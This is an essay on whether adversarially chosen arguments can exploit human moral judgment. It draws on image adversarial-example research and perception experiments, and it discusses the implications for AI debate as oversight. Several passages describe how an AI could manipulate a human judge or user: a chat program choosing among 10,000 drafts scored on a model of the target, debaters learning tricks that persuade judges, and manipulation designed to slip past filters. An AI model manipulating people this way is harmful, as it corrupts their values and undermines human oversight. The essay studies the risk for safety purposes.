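# Can human moral judgment be exploited by adversarial arguments? The evidence and what it means for AI debate

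## What an adversarial input to moral judgment would be

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. For example, an attacker can change the pixels in a photograph of a panda too slightly for a viewer to notice, and a network that had labeled the photograph correctly will name some other animal. Since at least 2018, AI safety researchers have asked whether human moral judgment has similar weaknesses. If it does, a system that searched through enough arguments might persuade people to accept almost any value position. Otherwise, deeply held moral attitudes should survive even very skilled persuasion. The question matters because some proposals for supervising advanced AI rely on a person to pick the better of two arguments.

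### How adversarial examples work

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" and treated the attack as a search problem. The attacker takes an image that the network classifies correctly, picks a wrong label, and looks for the smallest change to the pixels that makes the network give that label. For every network they studied and every image they tried, Szegedy and his co-authors found a change that worked and was hard to see. In much later work, the attacker instead sets a limit on the size of the change and looks for the change within that limit that most increases the model's error. Both methods require a measure of the model's error and a way to increase it slightly, but no theory of why the model fails.

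A linear model is enough to show why this is possible, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out. Suppose a classifier takes 10,000 inputs, say the brightness of 10,000 pixels. It multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A total above zero means "dog" and a total below zero means "cat". The attacker may shift each pixel by at most 0.05. To push the total down, the worst choice is to darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel then moves the total by 0.0005, all in the same direction:

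10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5

Now shift every pixel by the same 0.05, but toss a coin for the direction. The individual contributions are as large as before, but they mostly cancel. The sum of *n* random steps is typically about √*n* steps in size, which here gives

√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05

The same amount of change to each pixel has a hundred times the effect when someone chooses the directions instead of leaving them to chance. A picture with a total of 2 is comfortably classified as a dog, but the worst shift takes the total to −3. The combined effect of random shifts would have to be 40 times its typical size to change the classification, and a standard bound puts the chance of that below one in 10^347. A tester who tried only random shifts would almost certainly miss the weakness and could wrongly report that the classifier was safe.

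*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves the factor of √*n* for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard's *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends it to classifiers whose boundary between labels curves only gently. It also shows that a fairly poor search can be good enough. An attacker who can search only a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions still succeeds with a change about ten times the minimum, while pure noise in the 10,000-input example would need a change a hundred times the minimum.

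Real networks also withstand random noise better than targeted changes. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until they were hardly readable, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. Targeted changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and targeted changes raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The linear account probably doesn't fully explain this weakness in deep networks, though. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its basic assumption, that a network behaves linearly in the region around an image, and found more non-linearity in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The arithmetic illustrates how small effects can add up under a search, but the numbers shouldn't be applied to people.

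Adversarial examples built against one network often fool another. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, between 2% and 87% of the altered images also fooled a second model, depending on the pair. An attacker can therefore build an example against a surrogate model, a stand-in for the real target, and then try it on the target. This is the obvious route when the target is a person. No one can compute how a person's verdict would respond to each possible change of wording, but anyone with enough data can train a model to imitate the person's answers.

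### Debate, and why the judge matters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge, who may know far less than either of them, decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each system for winning. The method relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy. But the truth affects training only through the judge's verdict. If some way of arguing reliably persuades the judge regardless of its merits, training will favour it, even if nobody intended that, because debaters that happen on it win more often. In this sense training is an optimizer, a process that searches many possible messages for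 the one that best produces a chosen response, and the judge is its target. The safeguard is the opponent, who can win by exposing the trick if the judge listens. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) therefore describes debate as an amplifier, which could extend a strong judge's reasoning or magnify a weak judge's biases.

### What would count as an error?

When a neural network mislabels a picture of a panda, it has clearly made a mistake, because the picture has a correct label that doesn't depend on the network. A moral judgment may have no such label. If someone argues Nora out of one moral view and into another, it's unclear in what sense her judgment has malfunctioned, since she may just have changed her mind.

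In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested that human values might be open to this kind of attack. A commenter objected almost at once, asking how a value system could be out of line with itself. He argued that when we align an AI with someone's values, those values are the ground truth, so they can't be wrong, and that if there is an objective morality, the AI should follow that instead. Dai admitted that he had no formal answer. His intuition was that our values make sense only in a small region of possible situations and give more or less random answers outside it, and that it would be odd to treat those random answers as what a person really values. The commenter replied that every basic value is arbitrary, in the sense that no further reason stands behind it, and that he would expect to be indifferent to a truly alien choice, not random. If someone then persuaded him, it would more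 likely be by changing his beliefs about the facts. Dai answered that some values are still less arbitrary than others. A value that a person learned in childhood about familiar situations, or can defend with deep philosophical reasons, is less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain.

Another commenter argued that if people can never recognise the cases where their values misfire, the problem is hopeless, and if they can, they are immune. But people often recognise a mistake a week after acting on it. An error can do damage even if the person who made it could see it at another time or from another angle. This suggests looking for a standard in a gap between two judgments by the same person, which requires no outside moral truth.

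A standard also needs some limit on what the attacker may send. For images, the usual limit is that the altered picture must look like the original, but arguments have no good equivalent. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it is a small change to an existing input. The limits it describes range from allowing only changes that no human could detect to allowing anything. With no limit, the moral case becomes uninteresting, because someone may change Nora's verdict by lying about the facts even though her moral judgment has worked properly on bad information. Threats and bribes don't show much about her judgment either. The closest fit is what the paper calls a non-suspicious input, where the attacker can write anything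 that would pass as real. Here, that means an honest-looking argument without false statements of fact.

Here is an invented case to test the standards on. Nora sits on a hospital's ethics committee. She believes the hospital may not take one patient off a ventilator to give it to a second patient with better odds. One evening she discusses this with a chat program whose operator wants the rule changed. Before the conversation, the program drafted 10,000 messages, scored them on a model that imitates Nora's past answers, and kept the best one. That message contains nothing false. It makes a serious argument that leaving the ventilator where it is would also be a choice, and that the second patient will die as a result. It also gives the second patient a name and two small children, and refers to the first as "the current occupant". By the end of the evening, Nora thinks the hospital should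 move the ventilator.

Suppose instead that a colleague makes the same argument to her over lunch, plainly and without the children, and she reaches the same conclusion. A usable standard should classify only the evening version as adversarial.

The obvious standard for judging Nora's verdict is her own judgment after reflection. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* defines human values roughly as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". Ideally, someone has pointed out her biases, she has all the relevant knowledge, and she can think for as long as she likes. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. If Nora spends a month reading and talking to people and then returns to her old view, the evening's verdict was an error by her own standards.

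Theutcome of reflection depends partly on what Nora reads. She might reach one verdict if she starts with the memoirs of intensive-care nurses and another if she starts with health economics, even if she thinks hard in both cases. Then there is no single reflected verdict to compare with. If the operator's program also chooses her reading, the month only extends the influence it had on her that evening. A bad argument can also survive reflection if neither Nora nor anyone she talks to can find the flaw. And the lunch might fail the test, because people return to old views out of habit as well as wisdom. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* doubts that reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual humans. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay on the view that you should value what an idealized version of you would value, lists circularity and indeterminacy among the view's problems,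 and concludes that the view can't supply a privileged standard without strong empirical assumptions. Indeterminacy is the more serious of these two problems for Nora.

A more modest standard is consistency. A verdict is suspect if it flips when we change only details that the person judging considers morally irrelevant. This standard comes closest to the image case, where the label changes although the content stays the same. Suppose we swap the descriptions, so that the patient on the ventilator has the name and the children and the other patient is "the incoming case". If Nora now wants to leave the machine where it is, the wording decided her verdict. We can see that something has gone wrong without appealing to a moral truth, because by her own standards the two verdicts can't both be right, though the test doesn't show which one is wrong.

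A consistency test also depends on a list of details that count as irrelevant, and that list is itself a moral judgment that someone can attack. The program might have argued, plausibly, that having small children *does* matter. A manipulator can also try to make a person consistent, as fanatics often are. If the program had converted Nora to the rule that the machine always goes to whoever has the best odds, she could apply it evenly to every pair of patients and pass the test, however she came to accept the rule. And a good argument can leave a person inconsistent for a while. After the lunch, Nora may accept the new view for ventilators but not yet have thought about dialysis machines, which she would agree are no different.

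The remaining standard, disclosure, is whether Nora would still endorse the change once she learned how it came about. If she hears about the operator, the 10,000 drafts and the model of her own answers, feels tricked and takes the verdict back, that looks like manipulation. The lunch passes easily, since there is little to disclose. The advantage of this standard is that it deals directly with selection, which is what sets the evening apart.

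But an argument is no worse for having been found by a search. Lawyers and philosophers also discard drafts that don't persuade. If the point about leaving the machine in place is sound, Nora would be wrong to reject it because she was annoyed at how it was found. The opposite failure, in which she approves of being manipulated, is more worrying. She answers the question after the message has influenced her, and a thorough manipulation would also change her attitude to the manipulation. Converts frequently endorse the process that converted them. Her answer will also depend on how the disclosure is worded, since "it picked the message most likely to work on you" and "it picked the explanation you would find clearest" could both be fair descriptions of the same search.

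All these standards check one of Nora's judgments against another, so an adversary who can influence both can pass. An attacker who alters a picture of a panda, by contrast, can't change the correct label. This weakness may be tolerable in an experiment, because researchers can keep the persuader away from the second judgment by swapping the names, asking again after a week, or explaining the method and seeing who recants. It is a much more serious problem with a system that talks to someone every day. Any workable definition will share this weakness. An adversarial input to moral judgment is a message or sequence of messages, selected for its effect on a person, that produces a moral verdict the person's own considered standards would reject. Failing several of the checks is better evidence of such an input than failing any single one, but passing them all doesn't rule it out.

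### One verdict or a changed mind

The next morning, Nora might find the argument weak and return to her old view, or she might keep the new one, defend it against colleagues and vote based on it. Psychologists use the term attitude strength for the degree to which an attitude lasts, resists attack and guides behaviour, and a single answer at the end of a conversation is a poor measure of it.

An adversarial argument might change someone's moral values or only a single verdict, and which matters depends on the worry. If the worry is that AI systems could argue a population into new values, a change that fades within a day is not much of a threat unless that day is an election day. In debate, only the verdict counts. The judge decides once, and the decision is used as a training reward even if the judge would decide otherwise a week later. Evidence that moral attitudes are stable over months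 is therefore reassuring about mass persuasion but only weakly relevant to debate. Similarly, an experimenter who gets people to flip a verdict with clever wording has found something that could mislead a debate judge, but has not shown that anyone's values changed.

### Average case and worst case

Most research on persuasion measures an average effect. Researchers show one group a message, show a control group nothing or something unrelated, and report the difference in attitude between the groups, usually in points on a scale from 0 to 100. If a trial like this tested 1,000 messages and found a mean effect of 3 points, a reader might reasonably conclude that people are hard to persuade.

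That conclusion is fair for the messages in the trial, but it is weak evidence about the most effective message that exists. Suppose one message in a million would move the same people by 60 points. Such messages would add 0.00006 points to the average over all messages, and a random sample of 1,000 would have a 99.9% chance of containing none. A pool of ten million drafts would contain about ten, and an optimizer with a good enough surrogate model might pick them out. Similarly, random shifts to the 10,000-pixel classifier's input gave almost no hint of what a chosen shift could do. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image will rarely find.

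Averaging over people also hides how much the effect varies between them. A trial would show a mean effect of 3 points if everyone moved by 3, or if one person in ten moved by 30 and the rest didn't move. Those large individual effects matter to an attacker who can choose the message for each person, or who needs to persuade only one particular judge.

None of this shows that the 60-point message exists. The linear classifier is fragile because thousands of tiny effects add up, but the effects of words on a reader may not. A second vivid detail may do less than the first, and a tenth may make the reader suspicious. Unlike an image classifier, people can also stop reading, wait a day or ask a friend. It is quite possible that for firmly held moral views the worst case is not far from the average, but we can't tell from the average alone.

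A trial can set a lower bound on the worst case. If some message moved people by 10 points, the worst case is at least 10. An upper bound is much harder to establish. In machine learning, researchers proposed statistical detectors for adversarial images, and Gilmer and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner then broke many of them. A detector that works against a fixed attack may fail once the attacker takes it into account, and Gilmer and colleagues note that the side that has to commit first is at a disadvantage. Human moral judgment is mostly in that position, because it changes slowly while a persuader can adjust after every reply. The strength of the search for persuasive messages therefore matters at least as much as the size of the effect. Two essays that a researcher wrote in an afternoon barely test the worst case. If a system tried thousands of messages on real people, kept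 what worked and still failed to move them, that would be much better evidence that there is little to find.

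## Theoretical arguments that people could be argued into any value

Wei Dai bases his case that people have such inputs on the origins of human values, not on an experiment. Evolution, childhood and culture built these values piece by piece, and nobody checked how they would perform in unusual cases. Dai compares the result to a collection of machine-learning modules and argues that it is reliable only near the conditions that shaped it. A strong optimizer can search outside those conditions, among situations and messages that no one has ever encountered.

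Dai claims that human values make sense only in a small region of possible situations. Many people would accept the weaker claim that human judgment goes wrong in rare cases. If Dai is right, an optimizer doesn't need to find one of those rare cases, because a hard push in almost any direction will take a person out of the region.

An AI system could exploit errors in people's judgment without being hostile. If it sincerely tries to find out what people want most, it will look for the options they rate highest, and some of those ratings may be mistaken. A hostile operator has the further advantage that success is easy to measure. He can check whether the target now holds the view he wants, so he can train a system to bring that about. A defender would have to train a system to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody has a good measure of that.

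Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, agreed that some inputs make people behave badly, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. But he asked what the comparison with machine learning added, since the possible remedies look so different. His complaint seems fair. The comparison is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show how large the safe region is or how quickly judgment gets worse outside it.

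### Would people notice?

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley thought the comparison between people and image classifiers was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they do and don't know. The researcher expected quick moral intuitions to go badly wrong in strange environments, but explicit reasoning has worked well in conditions far from those in which it evolved. Image classifiers have a much more basic fault, because they fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they trained on.

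Dai answered that reasoning has its own adversarial examples: arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. He allowed that people with enough time and friendly company might eventually reason their way to correct judgments, though perhaps only the few who are especially good at it. The success of reasoning in engineering doesn't show that people can reason reliably about morality, because physical results can expose engineers' mistakes. If a persuasive argument about a bridge is wrong, the bridge may fall down. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out in *Can AI do philosophy?* that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, so a wrong moral argument could go on persuading people indefinitely.

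Dai did grant that people have one safeguard, which is that intuition and deliberation can check each other, and we feel confused when they disagree. Nora, the ethics committee member in the ventilator example, might find no fault in the argument for moving the machine and still feel that something was wrong. The check fails if both are wrong in the same direction, which can happen when someone wants the conclusion to be true. It also fails if someone is so confident in one that it overrides the other. Even when the check works, Nora has to decide which to trust.

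This safeguard's value depends on how many arguments the persuader can try. Suppose intuition misses one bad argument in ten, deliberation also misses one in ten, and the two fail independently. Then one bad argument in a hundred gets past both. That is good protection against a colleague with two or three bad arguments, but a program that drafts 1,000 will have about ten that would get through, and more if the two checks tend to fail on the same arguments. Such shared failures are a problem in machine learning, where images designed to fool one neural network often fool others, so combining several networks mostly doesn't help. Dai suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where human persuaders have already gotten past the safeguard. But cults and totalitarian movements also isolate and threaten people, so it is hard to say how much the arguments contributed.

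Another reply is that people also value not being corrupted, so an AI system that really shared someone's values would try hard not to corrupt them. Dai pointed out that many people don't worry about this, and that their AI systems might not either. Even a system that does worry may need to consult its user on a hard question without knowing how to ask without influencing the answer. If it is too cautious, it will hardly act at all. The reply also doesn't address systems that work for somebody else. Open-minded people are most at risk from these, because people who think they still have moral learning to do can't tell their own AI to block every message that might change their values, as people who are sure of their values can.

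Adversarial images may also reveal less about what a network has learned than people first thought. One explanation is that the network has learned patterns that do predict the label but that people don't notice. Another is that adversarial examples result from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In one experiment, a network trained to tell points on one high-dimensional sphere from points on a slightly larger one made no errors on 10 million test points, even though its boundary was in the wrong place along most axes. Neither explanation implies that the network is hopelessly confused, and some image experiments suggest that training on adversarial examples brings a network's judgments closer to human ones. A classifier is also a poor model of a person because it has no chance to reflect. People usually cope with an unfamiliar domain by experimenting, talking and passing on what they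 find.

This gives only limited reassurance about values. The sphere network was almost always right, yet a search could still find inputs it got wrong. Training on adversarial examples also requires a limit on the attacker and a supply of correct labels, and we have neither for moral judgments. Dai noted that if we ask people for the labels, their answers may already contain the errors we want to remove.

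### Twenty plausible steps

A persuasive wrong argument doesn't need a clever trick, because length may be enough. Say that a chain of twenty steps leads from something Nora believes to something she finds appalling. She thinks each step is 95% likely to be right, and the steps are independent. The chance that they are all right is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

At 95% confidence per step, one of the twenty is wrong on average. But hardly anyone keeps track of this during a conversation. The chat program asks Nora whether she accepts a step, she says yes, and they both then treat it as settled. Rounding 95% up to 100% hardly seems like a mistake, but after twenty rounds she is certain of a conclusion that the chain makes only 36% likely. The chain falls below even odds after fourteen steps. To be 95% sure of all twenty, she would have to be about 99.7% sure of each one, which is a lot to claim for a step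 in moral philosophy.

A conclusion can be true even if a step in the argument for it fails. If Nora would give the conclusion a 5% chance even when some step fails, her overall probability should be 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.05, or about 39%. So a careful listener who started at 5% should become much more confident in the conclusion, but not certain of it.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. If the steps are either all correct or all wrong, the whole chain is 95% likely to hold, the same as a single step. At the other extreme, a persuader might deliberately include exactly one bad step. If Nora has no idea which one it is, she would be right to call each step 95% likely, but the chain is certain to fail. Her estimates can also be too high, because a program that picks steps for how plausible they sound to her will favour steps she overrates. If the true reliability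 of those steps is 80%, the chain holds only about 1% of the time.

Philosophers have found short arguments for unwelcome conclusions without the help of any program. The best known leads to Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, from 1984. It starts with a large population of very happy people. Adding some people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, doesn't seem to make things worse. Evening out welfare between the two groups, at a level that raises the average, seems to make things better. Someone who accepts these steps and repeats them often enough ends up preferring an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living to the original one. Many readers accept each step but are appalled by the result.

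### Debunking a value by its origins

Some philosophical arguments challenge many values at once. In an evolutionary debunking argument, the premises are that natural selection shaped some of our values and that natural selection doesn't track moral truth, and the conclusion is that we aren't justified in holding those values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, propose using these arguments as test cases for AI systems. They argue that a system that loses its intended values when presented with one is probably vulnerable in other ways too. These arguments are also good test cases for people because they are serious and can support drastic changes.

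Dale and Saad explain the logic with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You no longer have a good reason to hold the belief, though it might still be true by coincidence. Philosophers have used the same reasoning against retribution, egoism, the preference for our own species, and moral rules that don't depend on consequences. The most ambitious versions apply it to all of morality.

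This gives a persuader many possible targets, because every value has some causal history. The program might suggest to Nora that her reluctance to take a patient off a ventilator is left over from an evolved aversion to harming people at close quarters. It might not mention that evolution presumably also shaped her concern for saving lives. If she then gave up her reluctance and kept her concern for saving lives, the persuader's choice of target would have decided the outcome, since the same argument was available against both. An honest debunker would need to explain why the argument applies to one and not the other.

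It is also hard to stop debunking beliefs at the right point. Dale and Saad imagine an AI system that correctly learns to reject a bias towards humans because it stems from tribalism. The system might then reject other beliefs with tribal roots, perhaps including sound ones about the importance of friends and family. They add that if a system has some leeway in how it responds, it might keep its intended values after any single debunking argument but still lose them over a series of such arguments. The same could be true of a person, and testing someone on one argument at a time would then miss the problem.

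### Refusing the conclusion

The standard defence is to conclude that at least one premise must be false because the conclusion is unacceptable. Dale and Saad allow something like this for the most ambitious debunking arguments. They say that when an argument targets a large part of what someone believes, it may be reasonable to reject the argument instead of overhauling the beliefs.

Nora can consistently reject the conclusion without saying which premise is false. Listeners often can't say, which can make the rejection look like a dodge. If the twenty steps together guarantee the conclusion, the conclusion must be at least as likely as the whole chain. So if Nora gives the conclusion a 1% chance, she has to give the chain 1% or less. She can do this by lowering her confidence in each step from 95% to about 79%, which still leaves every step more likely than not.

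She could also keep the steps at 95% and raise the conclusion to 36%. Logic requires her to change one of the numbers but doesn't determine which. Joe Carlsmith gives an example in *On the limits of idealized values*. Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit. He also thinks it is fine to buy a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the cases. An argument can show him that he has to give up one of these beliefs. Carlsmith supposes that he would decide the cases differ after all, but somebody else might start donating.

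The defence works equally well against sound arguments. A slaveholder in 1800 could have used it against abolition. Someone who finds it absurd that animal suffering matters much can use it against any argument that it does, and Dale and Saad consider the case against favouring our own species independently plausible. A podcast interview from Forethought, a research organisation, raises a similar concern about AI systems that reason about morality. If people select against answers that strike them as weird, they could lock in something mediocre.

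Dale and Saad still advise that AI systems should err on the side of changing their values too little. A powerful system that changes its values wrongly could cause a catastrophe, while people can correct one that changes too slowly. This advice applies to people only if they are eventually corrected, and the delay may harm others in the meantime.

How readily Nora should refuse also depends on where the arguments come from. If half of the shocking arguments her colleagues bring her are sound, refusing them all prevents as many corrections as mistakes. If a program picked an argument from 10,000 drafts for its effect on her, it may be much less likely to be sound, in which case she loses little by refusing it. Her feeling of conviction is also weaker evidence that the argument is good after a search like that.

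### Telling manipulation from conversation

Nora can only adjust for the source if she knows what it is. Dai raised this problem with Christiano, who had imagined a future in which automated systems read most messages before he does and tell him their intended effect. In Dai's example, an attacker tells an AI assistant to talk to Christiano in the attacker's name, for a very long time if necessary. The assistant tries to make Christiano believe some ideology and spread it to his friends, without sending anything a filter would flag. How could a filter tell this from an ordinary conversation about right and wrong?

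Christiano preferred to look at a message's effects instead of guessing whether its sender was malicious. He thought that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If the attacker drafts many messages and sends the one that should work best, an equally capable defender can predict the same effect and allow for it. In Christiano's simplest model, an AI estimates what he would conclude after ideal deliberation, using what he actually concludes as evidence. If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't predictably shift its final estimate, because the AI will already have corrected for the message's expected effect.

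Christiano acknowledged that nobody has defined the ideal deliberation in this model, that attackers may know things the defender doesn't, and that only the attacker sees the unsent drafts. A defender can tell which of two messages leads more strongly towards some conclusion, but can't always tell whether it does so through manipulation or good reasoning. Christiano expected the defender to notice a pattern after a few messages.

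It is doubtful that the pattern would help. If an honest friend's remarks would favour the conclusion half the time, twenty in a row would favour it by chance in about one in a million conversations, and the filter should flag the run. But if the conclusion is correct, an honest friend's remarks might favour it 95% of the time, and twenty in a row would then occur in 36% of conversations. Interpreting the run therefore requires knowing how strongly honest discussion would favour the conclusion, which is close to knowing whether the conclusion is right.

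Dai had sketched a different filter, which would learn what a friend might naturally say and flag anything unusual as a sign that an attacker had manipulated the friend. But a friend who had changed his mind for good reasons would also look compromised, and his own AI might advise him to keep quiet about it. Moral discussion would then depend on what the filters classed as normal, and a bad filter would be hard to fix because an attempt to improve it could look like another attack. Christiano rejected this design. He hoped that people could put off most moral deliberation until after the period of rapid technological change, but he worried that they would keep arguing on the internet and tell their AI systems not to protect them.

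Dai thinks the underlying gap is in metaphilosophy, meaning an account of which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true answers in philosophy. Forethought's *could ai help solve philosophy*, a 2026 interview with him, discusses whether people need such an account before they can trust AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future. Without one, it is unclear what a filter should look for.

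### Reflection that depends on its path

Christiano's model assumes that ideal deliberation would lead a person to one answer, but Nora's verdict might depend on what she read first. Carlsmith illustrates this worry with an imagined novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. If an altruist learns that the novel would convert her too, it is unclear whether her ideal reflection should include reading it. She might well call it brainwashing before she read it, but afterwards she would say that it had shown her a more compelling vision of life.

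Carlsmith thinks the problem may remain even if she reads everything, because two versions of the same person could have all the same experiences in a different order and end up with different values. Each would probably approve of how they reached their values, as converts often do.

He also considers whether persuasion is suspect when it would have worked regardless of its content. Under this test, an orator who could convince you of anything is suspect. But so is love of your home town, because you would have loved another town if you had grown up there. The test also fails to flag the novel, which works because of its content.

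If people's conclusions depend on the order in which they hear arguments, an adversary who chooses that order could influence their conclusions using only sound arguments. In *Sophistry on steroids*, McKenna (2025) considers some fears about persuasive AI overblown, but his central worry is similar. He fears that a few powerful actors could dominate the "marketplace of arguments" that supplies people's moral and political discussions.

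That doesn't mean reflection could end anywhere. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could or fill the universe with helium. He thinks that even if they disagreed about a lot, they might agree on enough to make some choices clear mistakes. A participant in *Dialogue*, an exchange about whether there is a natural concept of goodness, is more optimistic, believing that recent language models have grasped such a concept instead of merely mirroring human values. If very different minds did arrive at the same idea of goodness, the order of the arguments would probably matter less. Language models are weak evidence that they would, though, because the models all learned from much the same human writing.

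### How much argument alone can establish

It is easy to argue that some inputs would lead almost anyone to a bad moral verdict, and Christiano granted this without asking for an experiment. The claim that a strong optimizer could argue people into almost any value is much bigger. It requires that persuasive arguments exist for nearly every value, that the optimizer can find them, and that listeners stay persuaded after they have had time to think. We can't infer how likely any of this is from the origins of human values.

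Arguments about how good a persuader could get also conflict. A contributor to *slightly super persuasion will do* observes that persuading other people has long affected reproductive success, while mathematics hasn't. Evolution may therefore have left less room for improvement in persuasion than in mathematics, and AI may become superhuman at mathematics long before it becomes superhuman at persuasion. The contributor isn't confident of this, because language models already seem fairly persuasive. The same history should also have made people good at resisting persuasion, though practice against opponents doesn't guarantee robustness. The Go program KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself and is stronger than any human, but attackers have found ways to beat it.

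Believers in superhuman persuasion argue that a system that could imitate every existing persuader would succeed with most people most of the time. Any one salesman, politician or cult leader fails with most people, but most people are susceptible to someone. This argument assumes that the system can work out which approach suits which person. It also assumes that people who are susceptible to one kind of persuasion are susceptible to it on every subject, but a man who can't resist a good car salesman may be very hard to move on abortion.

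## Perception experiments with images built to mislead people

Theory leaves open how much a strong optimizer could sway a person. Researchers have come closest to measuring this in vision. They design images to mislead neural networks that stand in for the human viewer, then show those images to people. In 2018 this method shifted people's answers slightly. By 2023 it could change most of them, largely because researchers had found networks that better approximate human vision.

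### Brief glimpses and two wrong answers

In an early test, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues built images to fool ten networks at once, because a change that fools many models is more likely to fool another one. They also gave each network a first layer that blurs a picture roughly as the eye does, so the attack couldn't depend on detail viewers wouldn't see. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. A change of that size is visible on a screen, but people with time to look still recognize a cat as a cat.

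Most of the 38 participants saw each picture for only about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of a random high-contrast pattern. They then pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals, but any disturbance to a picture might have that effect. So the researchers also turned each change upside down before adding it to its picture, which kept its size and texture the same. The flipped changes altered the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright changes fooled those networks between 57% and 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the upright changes than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which appears to cover the same sessions, puts the difference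 in error rates at 4 to 9 percentage points.

The flipped control is imperfect, because an upright change might cover the ears that distinguish a cat from a dog while the flipped one covers a patch of carpet. When Veerabadran and his co-authors ran the cat and dog task without a time limit, people still got 13.5% of the pictures with the upright change wrong, against 8.9% of those with the flipped one. They accepted that some of the original effect might come from hiding useful parts of the picture.

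Elsayed and colleagues had a better control, in which both answers were wrong. When people had to choose between "cat" and "dog", for example, they might see an airplane altered to make networks label it "dog". If the alteration only degraded the picture, it would give people no reason to choose "dog" over "cat". Half the pictures targeted each answer, so a general preference for one button would cancel out. In all three pairs of categories (cat and dog, spider and snake, broccoli and cabbage), people chose the targeted answer reliably more than half the time. Loss of quality can't explain that result, so the alterations must have carried some information about the targeted category that human vision picked up. The bias was significant among people's quicker answers but not among their slowest ones.

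### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can guess how a machine will misclassify an image. They took 48 "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects, and asked 200 people to guess the label. Given the machine's label and a random one from the same set, people picked the machine's 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They did worse when the alternative was the machine's second choice, such as "pretzel" instead of "bagel" for a round golden blob, but they still agreed with the machine more often than chance on 71% of the images. Another version didn't mention a machine and asked people what each image was, with 48 labels to choose from. Their answers matched the machine's more often than chance on 81% of the images.

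Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and varied a lot from person to person and from image to image. They thought participants were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of answers. When they controlled for the choice of images, the answers on offer and other details of the design, agreement fell to near chance.

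Their reply weakens the case that people and networks see alike. The original result was also only indirect evidence about manipulation, because someone who picks "bagel" for an orange blob may not believe he is looking at a bagel. An attacker doesn't need a deep resemblance between people and networks, because a shallow cue is enough if people respond to it. But people must still respond the same way when the list of answers changes, and here they often didn't.

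### Small changes without a time limit

Brief exposure makes people unsure what they saw, so a weak signal can influence their answer. Veerabadran and colleagues created the same uncertainty while keeping the images on the screen until people answered. They showed two versions of one picture and asked a question that its obvious content couldn't settle. For instance, they might alter one copy of a photograph of an omelette to push neural networks toward classifying it as a cat, and the other copy to push them toward classifying it as a truck. Then they asked which omelette looked more like a cat.

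The largest change the researchers allowed was 16 levels out of 255, half the earlier limit, and the smallest was 2. Even at 2 levels, people in this experiment chose the version the networks favoured 52% of the time. Across all sizes, the bias was about 5 to 7 percentage points above an even split. The other two experiments of this type, each also with nearly 400 people, found biases in the same direction. In some blocks of trials, the researchers asked which copy looked more like a truck, and people's choices shifted accordingly, so they weren't just picking the sharper or uglier copy.

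A network not used to build the images chose the favoured version 85.3% of the time, compared with 52% for people. When people saw a single altered picture and had to name its contents, they made few mistakes even at 16 levels. These changes can sway a choice between nearly equal options, but they don't override what someone sees clearly. A two-point bias could still matter to someone who shows pictures to a million undecided people, since it would change about 20,000 choices. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that a politician's photograph might be altered to look more trustworthy, but they didn't test this.

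### Robust networks as surrogates

These attacks all used mostly ordinary networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) suspected that the effects on people were weak because of the networks, not because human vision is especially stable.

They first used adversarial training to make a network robust. In ordinary training, a network learns to label unaltered pictures. In adversarial training, a procedure searches for the small change to each picture that most misleads the network, and the network then learns the correct label for the altered picture. After many rounds, changes smaller than the limit used in training affect the network's answers much less.

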